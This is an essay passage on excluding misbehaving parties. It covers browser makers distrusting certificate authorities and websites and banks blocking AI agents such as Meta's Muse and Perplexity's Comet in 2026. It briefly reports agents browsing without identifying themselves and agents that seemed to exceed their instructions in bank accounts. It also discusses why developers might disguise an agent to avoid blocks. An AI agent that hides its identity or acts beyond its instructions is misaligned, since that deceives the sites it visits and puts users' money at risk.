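Intruders attacked both Comodo and DigiNotar in the same year, but only DigiNotar, the smaller company, was excluded. Size may have influenced those decisions, but other differences between the cases could also explain them. When Mozilla removed DigiNotar, it explained that the company had failed to report the attack, that nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and that attackers were already using them against real people. Comodo had reported its attack promptly and could identify all nine false certificates.

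Size does not fully protect a certificate authority. Symantec was hundreds of times larger than DigiNotar, and the browser makers still excluded it. Google gave Symantec about four months before rejecting new certificates from Symantec's old system, and it gave Entrust about four and a half. Entrust's existing certificates could be used until they expired, but many of Symantec's customers had to replace theirs early.

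Symantec may have benefited from its size in less direct ways. In 2015, Google caught it issuing test certificates for Google's own websites without permission. Google then required Symantec to publish its new certificates in public logs, and did not move to exclude it until 2017. Yet Entrust, a small authority, also had several years to improve before its exclusion. Symantec also had a business worth selling, so its owners lost much less than DigiNotar's.

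The severity of the offence explains much of the difference in speed. Attackers were using false DigiNotar certificates against thousands of people, so every day of delay endangered users. No comparable attack was known in the Symantec and Entrust cases, and those exclusions took months.

Whether an authority is excluded seems to depend more on how it responds to a mistake than on the mistake itself. Nelson and Rowley (2024) explain in *The Entrust distrust* that after a mistake, an authority has to disclose what happened and revoke the faulty certificates. Many of Entrust's mistakes were technical and harmed nobody directly. Revoking a certificate inconveniences the customer who bought it, so Entrust had a commercial reason to delay. Browser makers treated the delays as evidence that Entrust would put its customers' convenience ahead of the rules.

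The best evidence that dependence matters comes from within the DigiNotar case. DigiNotar was unimportant in most of the world, but the Dutch government used its certificates for many public services. Partly for that reason, and partly because the government's certificates seemed unaffected by the attack, Mozilla left them trusted in its first update. It removed them about a week later, after the government itself had stopped trusting DigiNotar. Microsoft then delayed its update by a week in the Netherlands, at the government's request, but released it immediately elsewhere. The offence and Microsoft's response were the same everywhere, so the difference in timing reflects how much users depended on DigiNotar.

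This supports Emerson's view that power is a property of a relationship. Dependence on DigiNotar gave it an extra week in one country but did not save it. The cases are too few and too different to show how much protection an authority gains from each extra percentage point of market share. They suggest that a large authority can expect more time and a better price for its business, but cannot rely on remaining trusted.

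The threat of exclusion has not kept every authority careful. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a commentary on the 2025 exclusions, criticises some authorities for repeatedly making the same mistakes. The deterrence condition predicts strong deterrence, because an excluded authority can lose almost all its website certificate business. Carelessness may explain the repeated failures better than calculation, since an organisation can neglect its procedures without deciding that the gain is worth the risk. Chunghwa as a whole also had less to lose, because certificates were a small part of its business.

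### Giving customers time to move

A browser maker that removes a popular certificate authority overnight mostly punishes websites and their visitors. Visitors who see warnings on many harmless sites may learn to ignore them, or switch to a browser that still accepts the certificates. Gradual distrust avoids much of this by accepting old certificates while rejecting new ones.

1. The browser maker announces a cut-off date. For Entrust this was originally 31 October 2024, and Google later moved it to 11 November.
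2. Certificates from before that date keep working until they expire.
3. Certificates from after that date produce a warning.
4. Each website moves to another authority when its certificate comes up for renewal, if not before.

A dishonest authority could backdate a certificate, so Chrome dates each certificate by the time an independent public log recorded it. If an authority has 1,200 customers with one-year certificates that expire evenly through the year, 100 of them have to switch to another authority each month. An immediate ban would force all 1,200 to switch on the same day.

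The authority loses new business immediately, but those who rely on it keep what they need until they have found a replacement. This is the strategy of finding a replacement first, from the illustration about a member that is hard to replace, except that the browser maker announces its plan. It can do so because an excluded authority has no obvious way to retaliate.

Mozilla found that even a long warning may not be enough. In October 2018, over a year after the plan became public, it postponed its last step against Symantec because more than 1% of the million most popular websites were still using the old certificates.

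Gradual distrust works only if the offender's existing certificates are safe enough to keep. It would not have worked for DigiNotar, because an attacker held an unknown number of its certificates. A customer can also renew just before the deadline and stay with the offender for the full life of another certificate. This loophole is shrinking because the industry's rules cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will cut it to 47 in 2029. Automated tools can also replace a certificate in minutes, which should make large authorities easier to do without.

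Excluded authorities can return openly in another role. After its exclusion, Entrust stopped acting as its own root authority and sold certificates that depended on SSL.com, according to the certificate reseller SSL2BUY. Symantec made a similar arrangement with DigiCert before the sale. Unlike Stark's change of name, these arrangements put a trusted company in charge of the work the offender had done badly. Writing for Google in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) also said that Entrust might regain its own place if it showed real change.

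AI agents could use a similar system if organisations issued credentials that linked each agent to its operator. Platforms could then stop accepting new credentials from a careless issuer and let existing ones expire, which would spare honest operators a sudden loss of access. A dangerous agent that was already active could do a great deal of damage before its credential expired, so a platform would have to revoke that credential at once.

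### Who could exclude the browser makers?

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main root stores, and each decides for itself which certificate authorities to trust. The authorities and browser makers write shared standards in the CA/Browser Forum, but an authority that follows those standards still needs each browser maker's approval.

One large browser maker can make a certificate authority almost useless by distrusting it, even if the others disagree. Chrome accounts for roughly two thirds of web browsing. Even a browser with a 3% share has some power, because 300 of an online shop's 10,000 monthly visitors would see warnings. If another authority's certificate works for everyone and costs about the same, the shop has no reason to keep one that triggers warnings. This resembles Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe, where a single vote could expel a member, except that the tribe's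 members could also expel one another.

Large authorities have to follow the browser makers' rules too. From September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two active roots for website certificates from each authority, and DigiCert is moving its customers to new roots in preparation. Chrome also bars roots in its store from serving other purposes, such as signing software, as Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*. Organisations that used the same roots for those purposes therefore have to change their systems, even if Chrome plays no part in them.

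Certificate authorities cannot threaten browsers in the same way. They issue certificates to websites, not browsers, so they cannot exclude Chrome by refusing to deal with Google. If they refused to certify Google's websites, Google could use its own certificate authority. Because Google runs a certificate authority, it also competes with the companies it judges. Its published reasons and the public incident reports help outsiders detect a biased decision, but outsiders cannot overturn one.

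Website owners could turn away visitors who use Chrome, but they would lose most of their audience, and websites that still accepted Chrome would gain those visitors. Users can switch browsers individually, though few choose a browser because of its root store. Mozilla's power is easier to escape than Google's because websites could more easily do without Firefox's much smaller user base.

Governments are the most plausible check on browser makers' power. A European law adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that member states supervise, although it lets browser makers take precautions when they have serious security concerns. The law limits how far a browser maker can abuse its power, but it could also protect a careless issuer that has government backing. Courts can also act, but in September 2025 an American judge declined to make Google sell Chrome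 after finding that the company had an illegal monopoly in search.

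## AI agents turned away from websites and platforms

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that sends email, books travel and shops for its user. Within weeks, Amazon, several American banks, an airline and a review site were turning away Muse or similar agents. These are the best-known cases of deployed AI agents being excluded. In each case, a company blocked other companies' software, and no group of agents took part in the decision. Most of the blocks applied to agents in general, regardless of how a particular agent had behaved.

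### Who blocked what

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' passwords (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and cannot see them.

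JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on 13 October that the bank would block outside agents from customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) quotes a narrower statement from a spokesperson, who said the bank refuses agents that obtain customers' login details. The bank still supports open banking, in which a customer authorises a service to receive account data without sharing a password.

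Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge on several of the other blocks.

| Company | What it blocks | Its reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Muse's access to its shop | Muse is unauthorised and does not identify itself |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that log in with a customer's password | Security; customers can use open banking instead |
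| Charles Schwab | Agents' access to customer accounts | Security |
| Yelp | Agents whose makers do not pay | They must join its data licensing programme |

Delta Air Lines also stops agents from booking tickets for their users. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi restrict outside agents, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026).

### Misconduct, money and mistakes

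Amazon's case against Muse comes closest to enforcing a norm. An Amazon spokesperson said applications that shop for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". Muse broke the first part of that rule if it browsed without identifying itself, and Meta broke the second by refusing to remove Amazon.

But Amazon wrote the rule and has a commercial interest in it, since it has its own shopping agent and sells advertisements that an outside agent can skip. Users have reported that Amazon also turns away xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the start-up Instinct. If those reports are right, Muse's conduct was probably not the main reason for the block.

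Tunguz (2026), in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, argues that Amazon and United Airlines block agents at the checkout to protect sales of ads and extras, such as seat upgrades and trip insurance. He estimates that these sales bring in 12% to 20% of revenue but 100% to 127% of operating profit, so the companies would roughly break even or lose money on everything else. Tunguz is a venture capitalist inferring a motive, but Amazon's later talks with Meta suggest that he is at least partly right.

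The banks have a stronger security case. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes an Axios report that some agents inside customers' accounts seemed to have exceeded their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately confirm it. Banks have good reason to exclude agents in advance, because a bank that waited for each one to misbehave might lose its customers' money first.

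A blanket ban gives agents no reason to behave well, because it shuts them out whether or not they comply. JPMorgan's rule does give developers a reason to stop asking for passwords, because it leaves them another way to get access. The German bank Scalable Capital limits the damage an agent can do without shutting it out. Since August, its customers have been able to place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but they must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

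*Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) suggests that Yelp would let AI agents in for the right fee. News publishers have set broader restrictions. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that more of them now disallow all bots by default, as bot traffic approaches the volume of human traffic. They usually do this in a file called robots.txt, which lists where bots may go but cannot stop a bot that ignores it.

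Some exclusions are accidental. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that websites can mistake agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. Users have found that agents that used to work on Cars.com and Amtrak no longer do. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those companies chose to block agents or their security software did so automatically. Accidental blocks do nothing to enforce a norm, because nobody tells the agent's developer what behaviour to correct.

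### What the courts decided

Amazon had already gone to court to exclude an agent. Before the AI company Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon warned that Perplexity's agents were not allowed in its shop. Perplexity declined to label Comet's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction (a temporary ban) in March 2026.

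The appeal depended on how Comet's assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail.

1. A user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser, on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon.
3. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for the next step, and the browser carries them out.

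On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI assistant accessing Amazon. The main American law against hacking punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court held that it was the user who accessed Amazon. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

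The ruling does not require Amazon to admit anyone, and Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks later. The ruling covers only one kind of design, so an agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers might be treated differently. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives an earlier example of such terms being enforced successfully. The data company hiQ won an appeal under the hacking law after copying public pages from LinkedIn, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

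Amazon took up the contract argument in a new complaint on 21 September. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling relied on how those servers behaved.

Amazon's customers are the ones who agreed to its terms of service, so if Amazon cannot hold the agent's developer responsible, it may have to enforce those terms by penalising shoppers it wants to keep.

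### Which side needs the other more?

Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) describes how this could hurt a business. An agent that cannot book on one site will finish the task on another, and the customer may never learn that the first site was an option. The agent may also remember the failure and avoid the site next time. Developers train agents on websites where tasks can be completed, so future agents may become better at using those sites than sites that block them.

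Nobody has to organise or intend this retaliation. It is a form of partner choice, except that agents avoid sites that do not work for them, whether or not those sites have broken a norm. Ginzburg runs a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and he gives no figures for sales lost this way.

A shop makes more money by blocking AI agents if enough of their users then visit the site themselves. Suppose a shop earns $2 from the goods in an average order, and another $6 from advertisements and extras if a person does the browsing. It earns $2 per customer if it admits the agent, and $8 from each customer who returns in person if it blocks the agent, so blocking earns more if over a quarter of them return. A shop that makes all its profit from advertisements and extras earns nothing from agents' orders, so it gains by blocking them even if very few customers return.

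Amazon could probably count on most of its customers to return in 2026. *AI购物冲击686亿美元广告生意，亚马逊与Meta重启Muse接入谈判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that few people were buying through outside agents. More than 400 million customers had used Amazon's own shopping agent over the previous year, while about 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October. Amazon also had its advertising business to protect, which brought in $68.6 billion in 2025, nearly a tenth of its revenue.

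Meta had more to lose, because shopping is Muse's most common use, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. But Walmart, Best Buy, Gap and Sephora let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to AI agents. In Emerson's terms, these alternatives make Meta less dependent on Amazon.

By late November the two companies were negotiating. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) identified advertisements and search results as the main obstacles. *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that Jassy was open to outside agents in return for a "fair exchange of value". Much of the negotiation seems to be about how to divide the money, whereas a company enforcing a norm would be expected to ask for better conduct. Amazon does also have concerns about the quality of Muse's recommendations.

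Shops could find it harder to turn agents away. Morgan Stanley has forecast that agents will handle 10% to 20% of American online sales by 2030. Orders may also be concentrated among a few agents. Between 19 and 25 November, Muse placed 52% of the agent orders that the fraud-prevention company Forter saw on its network of shops. A small shop that blocked such an agent could cut itself off from many customers, like a small company that blocked all mail from Gmail.

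### How a site recognises an agent

A site can exclude a particular agent only if it can tell that agent from other visitors. The simplest method relies on the agent to put its own name in the user-agent string, a short text that every browser sends to name its software. But the agent can also leave its name out or copy another program's.

Signed requests are harder to fake than unsigned ones. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that the internet company Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, lets a website check which operator an agent's request came from. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site it visits checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI adopted the standard early for its ChatGPT agent. A site can use a valid signature to confirm who sent a request, but not to tell whether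 the sender is honest.

As of October 2026, Meta and the customer-service company Sierra were developing another standard, Poppy, which also covers how an agent gets its customer's permission.

| How a site recognises an agent | Use in 2026 | Could a banned operator return? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Voluntary; Perplexity refused | Yes, by changing or omitting the name |
| Signed request | Some large operators sign | Yes, with a new web address and key |
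| Connection that the customer authorises | Established in banking, rare elsewhere | Only if the site or an intermediary accepts the new name |
| Public registry, such as ERC-8004 | In use, but with unreliable feedback | Yes, by registering again |
| Address, device and behaviour | Banks use these to find undeclared agents | Yes, if the agent can pass for a person |

A new web address costs around $10 a year, so signatures alone do not solve the problem of cheap names. A site can solve it by admitting only operators it already knows. This policy is an extreme version of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, because a newcomer gets nothing until a site approves it. It favours companies like Meta, which can negotiate with each large retailer, over small developers that cannot.

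Muse could hardly return under another name, since it needs its name to attract users, but its traffic is easier to disguise. An agent that uses an ordinary browser with its owner's password looks much like the owner. If it also runs on the owner's computer, it shares the owner's internet address, so a site that blocked the address would also shut out the owner, who is its customer.

Sites may also discourage honesty by blocking agents that identify themselves. Ginzburg's company, Encore AI, built imitations of popular assistants and sent them to more than 1,500 organisations' websites, where they identified themselves and read only public pages. By 23 October, 26% of the sites had blocked them, and only 1% offered customers a way to approve an agent for a limited task and later withdraw the approval. Ginzburg concludes that sites "filter for honesty rather than for risk". The survey did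 not test assistants that hadn't identified themselves, so it does not show how many of the same sites would have admitted one. Still, a developer that expects a quarter of sites to block an agent that identifies itself has a reason not to identify it, which makes it harder for sites to exclude agents that misbehave.

The companies did not mention a registry or a shared reputation score when they explained the blocks of autumn 2026. Each company decided for itself, so an agent banned by Amazon could keep shopping at Walmart.

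### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is closer to a community in which agents could exclude one another. It works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote posts up or down, while people are only supposed to watch.

The agents could ignore or criticise one another, but only the site could remove them. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, told NBC News soon after the launch that his own AI agent was deleting spam and hiding abusive accounts' posts without supervision. In that sense an AI agent was excluding other agents, but Schlicht had given it that power without a vote by the members.

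The owner of a banned agent could easily have registered another. The security company Wiz found in February 2026 that the site did not limit how many agents one person could register, and that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the site had exposed the keys to its agents' accounts, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Members might then have shunned an innocent agent for something an impostor wrote.

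In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for signs that agents enforced norms themselves. They found that posts telling other agents to do something were more likely than other posts to attract warnings about risky behaviour, although most replies were neutral. A warning is a mild sanction, and they did not test whether agents stopped dealing with those that ignored it. It is also unclear how far the agents acted on their own, because an owner can tell an agent what to post.
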